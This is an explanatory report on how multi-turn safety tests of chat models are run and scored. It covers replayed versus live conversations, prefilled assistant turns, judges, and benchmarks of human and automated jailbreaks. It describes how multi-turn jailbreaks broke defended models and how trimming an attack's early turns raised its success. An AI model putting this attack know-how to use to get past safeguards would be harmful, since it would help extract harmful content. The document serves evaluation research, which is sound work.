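# Scripted transcripts and interactive conversations in multi-turn safety evaluation

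## What are the ways to test a model over several turns?

A multi-turn safety evaluation measures how a chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, behaves over several exchanges. A tester prepares or conducts the conversation, the tested model writes some or all of the assistant's side, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the outcome counts as a failure. Some harms take shape only over a conversation. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that replies that look harmless one by one can together make a person dependent on the model or steer that person's decisions. A single-question test also can't show how the model responds when people seek harmful help in steps or keep pressing after a refusal.

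Testers run multi-turn conversations in three main ways, and the same model can score differently under each. The differences arise from what the model receives when it writes a reply.

### What the model receives

A chat model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it is given, so each time the user sends a message, the application sends the model the whole conversation again as a list of messages. Each message has a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and often "system" for the developer's standing instructions. The model writes the next assistant message, and the application adds it to the list.

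OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and gives a knock-knock joke as an example. The developer writes the user's opening, the assistant's "Who's there?" and the user's answer, then sends all three at once. The model continues the joke, even though it didn't write the assistant's earlier line. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta. Even then, the model still depends on the earlier text, and OpenAI still charges for it at every turn.

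A plain message list does not prove who wrote the assistant's messages. Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude and that developers can write their own. The tested model sees only a role label and text, so it has to infer authorship from the wording.

Anthropic now restricts how testers can edit a conversation's history on some Claude models. Claude models may reason before they reply, and developers receive that reasoning as an encrypted block, which they send back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check that returns an error if the developer has altered the messages before a block. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. It protects the reasoning blocks, so a tester can still send an invented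 history of visible text only. The model then continues the conversation without the private reasoning that would normally accompany its earlier replies, which is one small way an invented history differs from a real one.

Testers often use "prefill" for any assistant text they supply, whether it is a whole past turn or the opening words of the next reply. Anthropic uses the word only for a final assistant message that the model then continues. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept such a message, and later ones reject it. Testers can therefore still give current Claude models past assistant turns that the models did not produce, but can no longer supply the start of the next reply.

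### One conversation, run three ways

Take a harmless test of whether a model keeps to a rule under pressure. The conversation has four turns:

1. The user asks for a riddle and tells the assistant to keep the answer back until the user has made three guesses.
2. The assistant sets a riddle.
3. The user makes one guess, claims to be out of ideas and asks for the answer.
4. The assistant replies, and the judge records a failure if the reply gives the answer away.

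Suppose the tester has a recording of this conversation with another model. The riddle in the recording was about a candle, and the user guessed a match, "because it burns too".

| Turn | Full replay | Scripted user | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request and rule | Tester, in advance | Tester, in advance | Tester, in advance or live |
| 2. Riddle | Another model, in the recording | Tested model | Tested model |
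| 3. Guess and plea | Tester, in advance | Tester, in advance | Tester, after reading turn 2 |
| 4. Last reply | Tested model | Tested model | Tested model |

In the full replay, the tested model receives the first three turns already written and writes only the last reply. The candle riddle is called inserted history because it appears in the list as the tested model's own work, though another model wrote it.

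With a scripted user, the tested model sets its own riddle, so the conversation contains the model's own earlier replies, but the user's lines stay fixed. If the new riddle is about a river, the user still guesses that the answer is a match because it burns too, and the model has to handle an irrelevant reply as well as the pressure. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) call this conversation drift in *Audio MultiChallenge*, a test of spoken dialogue. They rejected the scripted design because once the model's first answer departs from the recording, the later user lines and the scoring criteria written for them may no longer make sense.

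The adaptive tester reads the river riddle before replying, then guesses a road. This kind of tester can also build on what the model has said, for example by asking for a bigger hint if the model has volunteered one.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models call software functions during a conversation, sets out the same three options and a drawback for two of them. A simulated user, meaning a language model that plays the user live, makes its own errors, which can obscure what the tested model did. Lines written beforehand depend on the conversation following a certain path, so a model that takes another path loses marks. Alkhouli and colleagues chose full replay because it isolates the model's behaviour at each turn and lets them compare that behaviour with a known right answer.

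### Who adapts, and whose history it is

The three designs differ in whether the tester adapts to the tested model and whether that model wrote the earlier assistant turns. People often use the word "interactive" without separating the two. In a full replay, the tester does not adapt, and the earlier assistant turns are not the model's own. With a scripted user, the model writes those turns itself, but the tester still does not adapt. In an adaptive test, the model writes its own turns and the tester adapts to them.

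An adaptive tester can also start from inserted history. In one set-up of *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), a language model trained to play the user continues an existing conversation by writing the next user line. In another, it writes two lines, so it can use the second to respond to the tested model's reply to the first.

Researchers describe where the conversation history came from using two terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing what to do. Text is on-policy if it comes from the tested model's own behaviour and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else. Alkhouli and colleagues call their test off-policy because human annotators wrote both sides of its conversations. They also suspect that one model did better in long conversations because the good replies already in the history served as worked examples. The terms don't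 specify whether the tester adapts to the model's replies. For example, a tester who saves a conversation with a model and later replays it to that same model is using on-policy text but cannot react to the model's new replies.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same 200 test cases in several of these ways in *TurnFlow*, which tests whether a model respects requirements that accumulate over a conversation, rather than whether it is safe. In one example, a beginner's spreadsheet grows, request by request, into an enterprise system that nobody could build in the couple of months the user allows. In the adaptive version, a language model reads the tested model's reply and notes what it did, a fixed table of rules determines the user's next move (correct a mistake, supply a missing fact, add a constraint), and a language model puts that move into words. In every version, the judge scores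 only the last reply.

| Version | User's lines | Earlier assistant turns | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Fixed | Supplied | 32.5% |
| Scripted user, lines frozen from an earlier run | Fixed | Tested model's own | 35.0% |
| Adaptive test | Live | Tested model's own | 36.5% |
| Scripted user, lines from templates | Fixed | Tested model's own | 43.5% |

Across 200 cases, full replay and frozen lines differ by five cases, and frozen lines and the adaptive test differ by three. Neither gap is large enough to rank the designs, although individual verdicts changed much more than these totals when the recording came from a different model. The two scripted versions differ by 17 cases, even though they are alike on both decisions. Chen and colleagues attribute the easier score to the templates, which state each requirement plainly, whereas a simulated user may paraphrase or omit it.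 The wording of a script can evidently matter more than whether the tester is scripted or live.

Evaluators can also vary the history while keeping the user's lines the same. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used finished conversations in which the user had revealed an ordinary task, such as mathematics, code or a summary, bit by bit. The researchers replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, normalised scores rose by an average of 0.027. In a smaller subset, they also repeated the placeholder until it matched the length of the original replies, and the gain was almost the same (0.068, against 0.069 for the short version). The shorter conversation therefore does not explain the gain, and something in the models' earlier replies must have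 lowered their scores.

The average is small, seemingly because a few replies are influential and many make no difference. When Li and colleagues neutralised one reply at a time in 237 conversations, 63.7% had at least one position where this improved the result. That percentage is probably too high, because they had picked conversations in which the model did worse than with the full task in one message. Each conversation also offered about six positions to try, so some would improve the result by chance.

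### What the judge counts

Safety tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which a judge finds that the model produced the harmful result the test sought. If the judge finds this in 12 of 200 cases, the rate is 6%. The rate depends on the judge's accuracy. Human judges are slow, so testers mostly use a language model with written criteria. Gosai and colleagues report that their model judge agreed with human evaluators 93% of the time. In *TurnFlow*, a language model only extracts the evidence, and ordinary code decides the verdict. The extractors that Chen and colleagues tried agreed with people on 88% to 90% of the cases they checked. Those extractors were used to judge task success, and a safety judge may do better or worse, but an error in one case out of ten is large compared with a difference of two or three percentage points between test designs. If the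 same judge scores both designs and errs equally often on each, part of the error cancels.

The judge can score only the last reply or every reply. In the riddle test, a model might print the answer under its own riddle at turn 2, then refuse to reveal it at turn 4. The model passes if the judge reads only the last reply, but fails if the judge reads both. For the same set of conversations, scoring every reply gives an attack success rate at least as high as scoring only the last. In a full replay, the judge has only one reply to score because the tested model didn't write the earlier ones.

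Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models*, run an adaptive safety test in which a judge scores each reply as it arrives. An unsafe reply ends the conversation, which then counts as unsafe at that turn and all later ones. After a safe reply, the tester continues or rewords its last line. The paper reports the share of conversations still safe after each turn, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the attack success rate up to that turn. Between the first and fifth turns, this rate rose from 26.3% to 68.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.6% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model in the main comparison. Both models are now old. The rate could not have fallen under this way of counting, but the size of the rise is still informative. However, it mixes the effect of a longer conversation with the effect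 of giving the tester five tries.

### Why testers replay at all

Recorded conversations can't react to what a model says, as real users do, but they are cheaper to test with. A full replay needs one reply from the tested model, while a live conversation with five user lines needs five. The model also rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so the total input grows faster than the conversation does. With user lines of 100 tokens (the word fragments by which developers are charged for text) and replies of 300, a five-exchange live test sends the model 4,500 tokens in total and a full replay sends 1,700. Stored prompts can lower the price of repeated text, but an adaptive test also requires paying for the tester. One recording can also yield several test cases. Alkhouli and colleagues got 506 from 109 conversations by cutting them at every point where the assistant called a function.

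The reason benchmark designers give most readily for full replay is that it makes models easier to compare. Every model answers exactly the same text, so a difference in scores can't be due to one model having had a gentler conversation. Gosai and colleagues give this reason for their design, and so does *MultiVerse* (2025), a test for models that handle images as well as text, which uses a supplied history by default. *MultiVerse* also includes a setting in which each model generates its own history, because a supplied one may suit some models' style and ability better than others'.

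Replays are also highly repeatable, because only the last reply can vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues measured this as a control. When they gave models their own recorded conversations and asked for only the last reply again, none of the verdicts changed. When they kept only the user's lines fixed and the models wrote all their replies again, 3.6% of the verdicts changed. This stability helps developers check whether a new version has fixed a particular failure.

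A replay can also put any model straight into situations that a live test would seldom reach. Some failures appear only late in a long conversation, after an unusual run of events, and a tester could hold hundreds of fresh conversations without reaching that point. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about chat logs from deployed systems, whose volume lets researchers study rare events that controlled studies might miss. The recordings in *Audio MultiChallenge* come from people who talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it made the kind of mistake they were looking for. Every other model then starts just before that mistake, so the replay cannot measure whether it would have got there by itself.

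## What do the published benchmarks hold fixed?

Most safety benchmarks test models against attacks collected in advance, as Jain, Hartmann and Li point out in *Adaptive Adversaries*. This is true of both single-turn and multi-turn benchmarks, but multi-turn benchmarks differ in how much of the original conversation they keep. Some store both sides, while others store only the user's messages, so the tested model or another model must supply the replies.

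Researchers rarely compare benchmarks by what they hold fixed. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) compare *SafeDialBench* with eight other benchmarks by size, language, number of turns, number of scenarios and types of attack. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, compare five multi-turn datasets by turns, size, number of distinct harmful requests and a diversity score. Neither paper's comparison table has a column for who wrote the assistant's turns or which reply the judge scores.

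Two older benchmarks appear in both tables. CoSafe, by Yu and colleagues (2024), has 1,400 three-turn conversations in which the user refers to a harmful subject indirectly, for example with a pronoun. In RED QUEEN, by Jiang and colleagues (2024), the user conceals their intent. Song and colleagues count 56,000 conversations in RED QUEEN, made by putting each of 1,400 harmful requests into 40 templates, while Cao and colleagues list 5,539. Two papers that report a result "on RED QUEEN" may therefore have used different sets of conversations.

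| Dataset | Size | User's lines | Earlier assistant turns | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe (2024) | 1,400 conversations, 3 turns | Fixed | Not covered by either comparison | Not covered by either comparison |
| RED QUEEN (2024) | 1,400 requests in 40 templates, up to 5 turns | Fixed, from templates | Not covered by either comparison | Not covered by either comparison |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (2024), original test | 240 requests for each defence | Live, written by people | Tested model's own | The attack that each person submits |
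| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, released data | 537 conversations, 2,912 user lines | Fixed | Removed | Left to whoever reuses the lines |
| SafeDialBench (2025) | 4,053 conversations, 3–10 turns | Fixed | Written by GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM | Every turn, and the lowest score counts |
| MultiBreak (2026) | 10,389 sequences of user lines, 2–6 turns | Fixed, generated before any reply exists | None supplied | The response to the whole sequence |

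Some newer results come with even less detail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how 54 models hold up against single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but the company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that includes the company's own adversarial set. Its summary refers to "common adversarial techniques" but doesn't give the number of turns.

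### Replaying both sides

SafeDialBench is the clearest full replay in the table, although its conversations began as live ones. An annotator picked a scenario, a type of harm and one of seven attack methods, then wrote an opening line to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. After reading the chatbot's answer, the annotator wrote the next line to suit it. The conversation ended when it was long enough, the attack had clearly worked or the chatbot had firmly refused. Experts reviewed each conversation twice, checking that it made sense and that the attack was effective and subtle.

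Cao and colleagues then give the finished conversation to each tested model as "golden context", which they say makes the dialogue smoother. It does keep the user's lines coherent, since a fourth line that picks up a phrase from the third reply still follows a reply containing that phrase. But that reply came from another chatbot, now two or three years old, and the annotator was responding to the way that chatbot tended to reply.

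The judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-72B, score every turn from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the score for the conversation. Because each turn uses the golden context as its history, a seven-turn conversation seems to become seven separate tests of increasing length. The tested model answers the first line, then the second line after a recorded first reply, and so on. If it refuses the second line, the judges score that refusal, but the history in the next test contains the recorded chatbot's answer instead.

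This limits how well the benchmark can measure one of the three abilities it scores, which is whether a model keeps to a safe position under sustained pressure. The judges can check whether the separate replies agree with each other, but not whether the model stands by an earlier refusal, because later prompts don't include that refusal.

Taking the lowest score makes sense because a single harmful reply can do damage, though it also makes longer conversations harder to pass. The resulting scores differ little between models. For identifying aggressive content, the averages for the 18 models in the main results range from 6.64 to 6.96 out of 10. This may be partly because every model answers after the same recorded replies, but the judges may also be too coarse to detect differences. Cao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with human experts a little over 80% of the time.

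### Live attacks, published without the replies

The best-known human attack data has the opposite gap, because it keeps the user's lines and omits the assistant's. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) worked with experienced red teamers, whose job is to attack models to find their weaknesses. Most of these red teamers had already tested at least three leading models before release.

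They attacked four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful output. LAT trains the model against disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. They tried to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for such tests.

The red teamers worked in an ordinary chat window. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. Li and colleagues did not let them edit the model's earlier replies or supply the start of its next one, because a normal chat user can't do either. In every successful attack, therefore, the defended model had written all of its earlier replies itself.

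Each request went through several people:

1. A first red teamer had 30 minutes to obtain the harmful answer, then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. If it was only partly successful, a second red teamer started again from scratch, without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked any full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried from scratch, and a second reviewer checked that attempt.
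4. GPT-4o screened the attacks that the reviewers had approved, to remove remaining false positives.

For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks. In the middle column below, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | People, live | Any of six automated attacks | Average time for a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
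| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 16.5 minutes |

People passed 70% against three of the four defences. The gap is large enough that the single-digit rates from automated attacks were clearly a poor guide to what a determined person could do. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack and turned out weaker against people, so the automated scores didn't even put those two in the right order. (The CYGNET figures come from different set-ups, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.)

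It's much harder to say how much of the gap comes from having several turns. The red teamers also had more time, up to three independent attempts, and human ingenuity. Li and colleagues found that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn, but they didn't ask the red teamers to try with only one, which they suggest as future work.

In a separate experiment, the red teamers attacked a model that had undergone machine unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They recovered the answers to 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. Few of the red teamers had a technical background in the subject, and they had unlimited time per question, so their rate isn't comparable with the HarmBench rates.

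The published dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 2,912 user lines from 537 successful conversations, an average of between five and six per conversation. It includes the system messages, the main tactic, the time taken, the temperature and the red teamer's notes on the reasoning behind the attack. Li and colleagues removed every model reply, along with many conversations about biological, chemical and computer security, to limit misuse and comply with US export controls. Removing the replies was reasonable because they are the harmful part, but the data no longer shows what the red teamers were reacting to.

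Someone who reuses these lines can either run a scripted-user test or have another model fill in the missing replies and run a full replay. So two teams could both report a score on Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks after running different tests.

Neither team would be repeating the original experiment. When live red teamers met an unexpected refusal, they tried something else, but the file contains only the attack that finally worked against one particular defence. A low score on a new model could mean that the model is more robust, or equally that the attack was tailored to another model and the same person could have found a different one that worked within 30 minutes.

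The percentages also have different denominators. CYGNET's 70.4% is a share of 240 requests, and the red teamers started from scratch on each one. If a new model fails on 30% of the released conversations, that is a share of attacks that had each already succeeded somewhere, so it doesn't show that the new model is less than half as vulnerable as CYGNET. The released set leaves out the failed attacks and some of the successful ones, since the four human rates in the table above add up to 685 successes and the set has only 537 conversations.

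Other testers have also converted live attacks into fixed items. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* describes how HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford, reuses transcripts of people attacking a model as a fixed bank of 995 prompts. It has results for 81 models and marks the set as saturated, meaning that the scores leave little room to distinguish between models. Models have no doubt improved since those people wrote their prompts, but the people would also have adapted to a newer model, and a fixed bank can't measure how well that would have worked.

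### When the next line no longer fits

In the earlier riddle test, the scripted guess no longer suited the new riddle, but the user's request was still clear. In a longer script, the request itself can get lost. Suppose that the recorded model had volunteered a hint with its candle riddle. The person pursued the hint, and the script now reads:

1. Ask for a riddle and say that the answer must wait until after three guesses.
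2. Ask the assistant to repeat its hint in plainer words.
3. Say that the plainer hint helps, and ask which room people usually keep the thing in.
4. Ask what it is called.

Suppose a new model sets a riddle about a river and offers no hint. If it responds to the second scripted line by pointing out that it hasn't given a hint and then giving one, the script still works. But it might instead decline to give any hints before the first guess. In the third line, the user then thanks the model for a hint it has just refused to give and asks which room people keep the answer in, which makes no sense for a river. By the fourth line, the model may reasonably reply that it doesn't know what the user is referring to.

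The judge checks for the answer to the riddle, doesn't find it and records a pass. A model that understood the request and said that the user still had three guesses left would also pass. Only this second model would have shown that it keeps to the rule under pressure, because the first was never properly asked for the answer.

Refusing the request and failing to follow the script are therefore separate outcomes, but an attack success rate counts both as "no harmful result". Suppose a tester runs 200 scripted conversations. The model does the harmful thing in 40 and refuses a clear request in 100, and in the other 60 the final line no longer makes sense. The attack success rate is 20%, but it's about 29% among the 140 conversations in which the model faced the request.

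It would be a mistake to drop the 60 broken conversations and report 29% alone. Some probably broke because the model refused an earlier step, which counts in the model's favor. Others broke because the model changed the subject or asked a question that the script had no reply to, which has no bearing on safety. Reporting all three counts avoids having to choose how to treat the broken conversations. To sort them fairly, someone would need to read each conversation up to the last user line and decide whether that line is still a request for the thing being tested, before looking at the model's answer.

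A script can still be a valid test after an early refusal. People do ignore refusals and press on, and if the last line states the whole request by itself, the model's answer to it is good evidence. A line may stop making sense if it refers to something the assistant was expected to say, but references to the user's own earlier words still hold however the replies change.

This makes some attacks much more fragile than others. In the classification that Li and colleagues use, a "direct request" asks for the harmful content, so it loses little when the replies change. A "hidden intention streamline" is a series of steps that look harmless separately, and each step may build on the model's last reply. Attacks that use pronouns, as in CoSafe and part of SafeDialBench, are also fragile when the pronoun refers to something in a reply. Scripted tests tend to make models look more robust to fragile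 attacks than they are.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. If a scripted user message thanks the model for help it refused to give, the model may accept the false premise and continue as if it had agreed. That would be a real weakness, but not the one the original conversation tested.

### Lines written without waiting for replies

One way around the problem is to write user lines that don't depend on any particular reply, as MultiBreak does. Song and colleagues fine-tuned three fairly small language models to turn a harmful request into a sequence of two to six user lines. These models generate the whole sequence before any target model has answered, so the lines can be based on what a typical reply would contain but not on the actual replies.

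The researchers sent each sequence to five target models and had automated judges look for harmful results. They kept a sequence if it succeeded often enough across the targets and still matched the original request. If it worked on only some models, another language model rewrote it and the researchers tested it again. They discarded the rest, then trained the generators on the successes and repeated the process. The final set has 10,389 sequences for 2,665 distinct harmful requests, or about four per request, and results for the same request are unlikely to be independent.

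This selection should also remove most stale lines, because a sequence that repeatedly stops making sense when the targets answer unexpectedly won't succeed often enough to be kept. The sequences that remain are coherent across five different models' replies.

Song and colleagues report an attack success rate for MultiBreak up to 54.0% higher than the next-best dataset's on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and up to 34.6% higher on GPT-4.1 mini. They take this as a sign that MultiBreak's attacks are stronger, which may well be right. But the next-best dataset on the DeepSeek model was Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, and people wrote its lines in response to replies that are now missing. Part of the gap could therefore come from that dataset being less suited to a scripted test. Counting how many of the human conversations stopped making sense would help to settle this.

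Another result in the same paper suggests how weak reused prompts can be. Before training their generators, Song and colleagues pooled five existing multi-turn datasets, including SafeDialBench and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, and kept the prompts that worked best on commercial models. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these prompts succeeded 10.77% of the time, compared with about 6% for CoSafe and 7% for RED QUEEN. Yet in live conversations, people had broken specially defended versions of the slightly older Llama 3 8B on 52% to 88% of requests. The requests, judges and number of attempts all differed, so the reuse of old prompts can't explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who had seen only the first set of numbers would have badly underestimated how often people could break a model of this kind.

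### How much of an attack does the model need to see?

If an attack's later lines depended heavily on the conversation before them, removing that conversation should ruin the attack. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* on attacks by two adaptive automated systems, X-Teaming and TROJail, which use up to five turns per attack.

The researchers took a successful attack and removed its earliest user lines. They sent the remaining lines, word for word, to the same target model in a new conversation, and the model wrote fresh replies. In this report's terms, each rerun is a scripted-user test that starts partway through the script.

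A judge scores the original attack (*v*) and reruns that use only its last *k* lines (*v*ₖ). The effective horizon is the smallest *k* for which *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε, where ε is a small drop that the researchers tolerate. Dividing the horizon by the number of lines in the original attack gives a ratio. If a five-line attack needs only its last two lines, the horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. If no rerun reaches *v* − ε, even with all the lines, the horizon is undefined.

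On 200 harmful requests, two-line attacks had an average ratio of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-line attack can only score 0.5 or 1, so the last line alone was enough in roughly 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. Longer attacks averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. Because few five-line attacks had succeeded, Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming on 1,500 requests to get more of them, and the 111 successes averaged 0.51.

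This is fairly direct evidence about stale lines, and it's more encouraging than the riddle example. In these two-line attacks, the attacker wrote the second line after reading the reply to the first. More than half the time, the second line still worked when the first line and its reply were removed. At least in these automated attacks, many late lines contain most of the content required for the attack to work.

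The figure of one half could arise by chance. Replies vary from run to run, and the researchers look for the shortest version that works, so each attack gets several chances to appear short. Suppose that earlier lines made no difference and every rerun had the same one-in-five chance of matching the original score. Among attacks that matched it at least once, the average ratio would be 0.72 for two-line attacks and 0.51 for five-line ones, almost exactly the X-Teaming averages.

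That coincidence means that a ratio of one half can't be read as "the model needed half of the history", because the ratio depends on how repeatable the attacks are as well as on how much context they use. It doesn't prove that the reruns were so unreliable. Under the same assumption, about a third of the five-line attacks would never recover, even with all their lines, so a high recovery rate would rule the explanation out. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each rerun to get firmer estimates. The share of undefined cases would also be useful, because it would show how often a script fails against the model the attacker wrote it for.

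A second experiment suggests that earlier conversation history can make an attack less likely to succeed. It used 159 HarmBench requests and gave attacks that had failed after five turns another five. With X-Teaming, continuing from the end of the failed conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. Returning to the most promising turn with all the earlier history raised it by 10.5 points, while returning to that turn with only the lines inside the effective horizon raised it by 17.4. The pattern held for the newer models in the group, including GPT-5.6 Luna, where the three approaches raised the success rate from 13.8% to 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%, respectively. Some of the advantage of the shortened history may come from the extra reruns needed to find the shortest version, because the target could answer differently each time.

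The early turns may still help the attacker find out what to ask later. When Wei and colleagues trained an attacker and gave the early turns no credit for eventual success, results improved in five of nine settings and got worse in four. Giving those turns a little credit improved results in all nine. An adaptive tester may need five turns to discover two lines that work, and a benchmark that publishes only those two lines leaves out how the tester found them.

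The study is a reason not to treat a benchmark's number of turns as a measure of how much the test depends on conversation. A five-turn item may be a two-turn attack with three turns of preamble. It is unknown whether this is also true of human attacks. The red teamers in the 2024 study usually took several turns, but nobody has reported removing their early messages to see which ones mattered.

The study also can't show how much the recorded replies matter in a full replay, because it varied the user's turns and had the target write new replies every time. SafeDialBench doesn't fill this gap either, because it gives every model the same recorded replies and never lets a model continue from its own. To measure how those replies affect the score, a tester has to keep the user's turns the same and change who wrote the replies.

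## Why can a recorded history give the wrong failure rate?

A full replay measures how often the tested model fails after conversations that another model had. In use, the tested model will have its own conversations, and these may rarely reach the point where the recording stops. The replay can then give the wrong failure rate for ordinary use, even if the judge makes no mistakes and the last user line is clear.

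### Two averages

Call everything before the last reply the history, *h*, and suppose that the user follows the same script or strategy with every model. The results then depend on three quantities:

- *f*(*h*) is the probability that the tested model's last reply is a failure after history *h*.
- *r*(*h*) is the share of the recorded model's conversations that have this history.
- *t*(*h*) is the share of conversations that would have this history if the tested model wrote all its own replies.

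Both failure rates are averages of *f*, with different weights (Σ means adding up over all possible histories):

Replay rate = Σ *r*(*h*) × *f*(*h*)

Own-history rate = Σ *t*(*h*) × *f*(*h*)

The tested model writes the last reply in both cases, so *f* is the same. The difference between the rates is Σ [*r*(*h*) − *t*(*h*)] × *f*(*h*). It is zero if the two models reach every history equally often, or if the history doesn't affect the last reply. The history often does affect it. When Li and colleagues neutralised single replies in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, they could turn failure into success in 48.4% of the 157 conversations with pass-or-fail tasks.

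The two rates can also agree because errors cancel out. Chen and colleagues picked *TurnFlow* cases in which one model had passed and another had failed in their own live conversations. When they gave the failing model the passing model's full history, 62.5% of its failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the failing model's history, 60.4% of its passes became failures. Giving a model its own recorded history had changed no verdicts. If a test set had equal numbers of these failures and passes, swapping the histories would leave the overall pass rate almost the same, even though most of the individual verdicts would change. These percentages apply only to cases where the two models disagreed, so the share of changed verdicts across all cases would be lower.

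### A worked example

In the riddle test, suppose the user asks for a hint, then a plainer hint, then the answer. The assistant fails if it reveals the answer. The recorded model gives each hint with probability 0.9, while the tested model gives each with probability 0.3. The tested model reveals the answer with probability 0.8 if both hints are already in the conversation, and never reveals it otherwise.

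| Test | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay, successful recordings only | 0.8 | 80% |
| Full replay, all recordings | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 64.8% |
| Live, up to three tries for each hint | (1 − 0.7³)² × 0.8 | 34.5% |
| Scripted user, no retries | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 7.2% |

If the tester keeps only the recordings in which the user got the answer, every history contains both hints, so the tested model always starts one step away from failure. Keeping all the recordings lowers the failure rate to 64.8%, because the recorded model withheld at least one hint in 19% of them. The rest of the drop, from 64.8% to 7.2%, is due to the difference between the models, since only 9% of the tested model's own conversations contain both hints.

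In the live test with retries, the tester deletes each refusal and asks again from the same point, which testers call rollback. With three tries, the chance of getting a hint rises from 0.3 to 0.657. Retries alone therefore raise the failure rate almost fivefold, so comparisons between test designs also need to account for the number of attempts.

The 80% figure is correct only as a measure of how often the model fails after the first two steps of an attack have succeeded. That rate is relevant for a developer who can write the assistant's earlier messages. A person using an ordinary chat window has to get the hints from the model first.

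The example assumes that all hints are equivalent, whoever wrote them and however they are worded, although a model may react differently to replies it didn't write. It also assumes that giving the first hint doesn't make the tested model more likely to give the second. If the first hint raised the probability of the second to 0.6, the scripted rate would double to 14.4%. The example further assumes that the three tries are independent. If a model that refused once would always refuse the same request again, retries would add nothing and the rate would stay at 7.2%. A tester who finds a better wording after each refusal could get a rate above 34.5%.

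### When recorded refusals hide a weakness

Recordings can also make a model look safer than it is. This would happen if the two models swapped roles, so that the cautious one made the recordings and the tester evaluated the one that gives each hint with probability 0.9. If the tested model also reveals the answer 80% of the time after both hints and never otherwise, it would fail in 64.8% of its own conversations. But only 9% of the recorded histories would contain both hints, so replaying all of them would give a failure rate of 7.2%.

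In most of these replays, the tested model receives a history in which it appears to have already refused. The user's last line may then no longer make sense, or the model may keep to the earlier refusal. In either case, the judge records a pass, and the tester doesn't learn how readily the model gives out hints.

A tester who knows only that the recordings came from an older model can't tell whether they overstate or understate the failure rate. Newer models are often more cautious, so replaying old successful attacks would overstate it. But a new model may be more willing to help with a particular preparatory step, perhaps because its developer trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests. The direction of the error depends on how often each model gives the preparatory replies, which the tester can measure only by letting the tested model write them.

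### Reweighting the recordings

If the tester has kept every recording, statistics offers a correction called importance weighting. For each recorded reply, the tester divides the probability that the tested model would have written it by the probability that the recorded model would have written it. The weight of a recording is the product of these ratios over all the earlier assistant turns:

*w*(*h*) = Π [tested model's probability of the reply ÷ recorded model's probability of the reply]

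In the original example, a recording with both hints has a weight of (0.3 ÷ 0.9)² = 1/9. Out of 100 recordings, 81 contain both hints, and the tested model fails on 80% of those, or 64.8 on average. Each failure counts as one ninth, so the weighted total is 7.2 failures per 100 recordings, or 7.2%, the same as the scripted rate.

The user's lines don't enter the weight, as long as the user would have written the same lines after the same replies. In principle, the tester could therefore use old recordings of an adaptive attack to estimate how a new model would do against it. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) argues for this kind of method, called off-policy evaluation, because live conversations with people are expensive. It favours versions that don't need the recorded model's probabilities, which are often unknown when the logs come from several systems.

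The correction fails if the tester kept only the successful recordings. Suppose the recorded model always gave the answer after giving both hints, so 81 of the 100 recordings succeeded. Each has a weight of 1/9, and averaging over those 81 gives a failure rate of 8.9%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of recordings. Because the 81 weights are identical, they cancel, and the result is 80% again.

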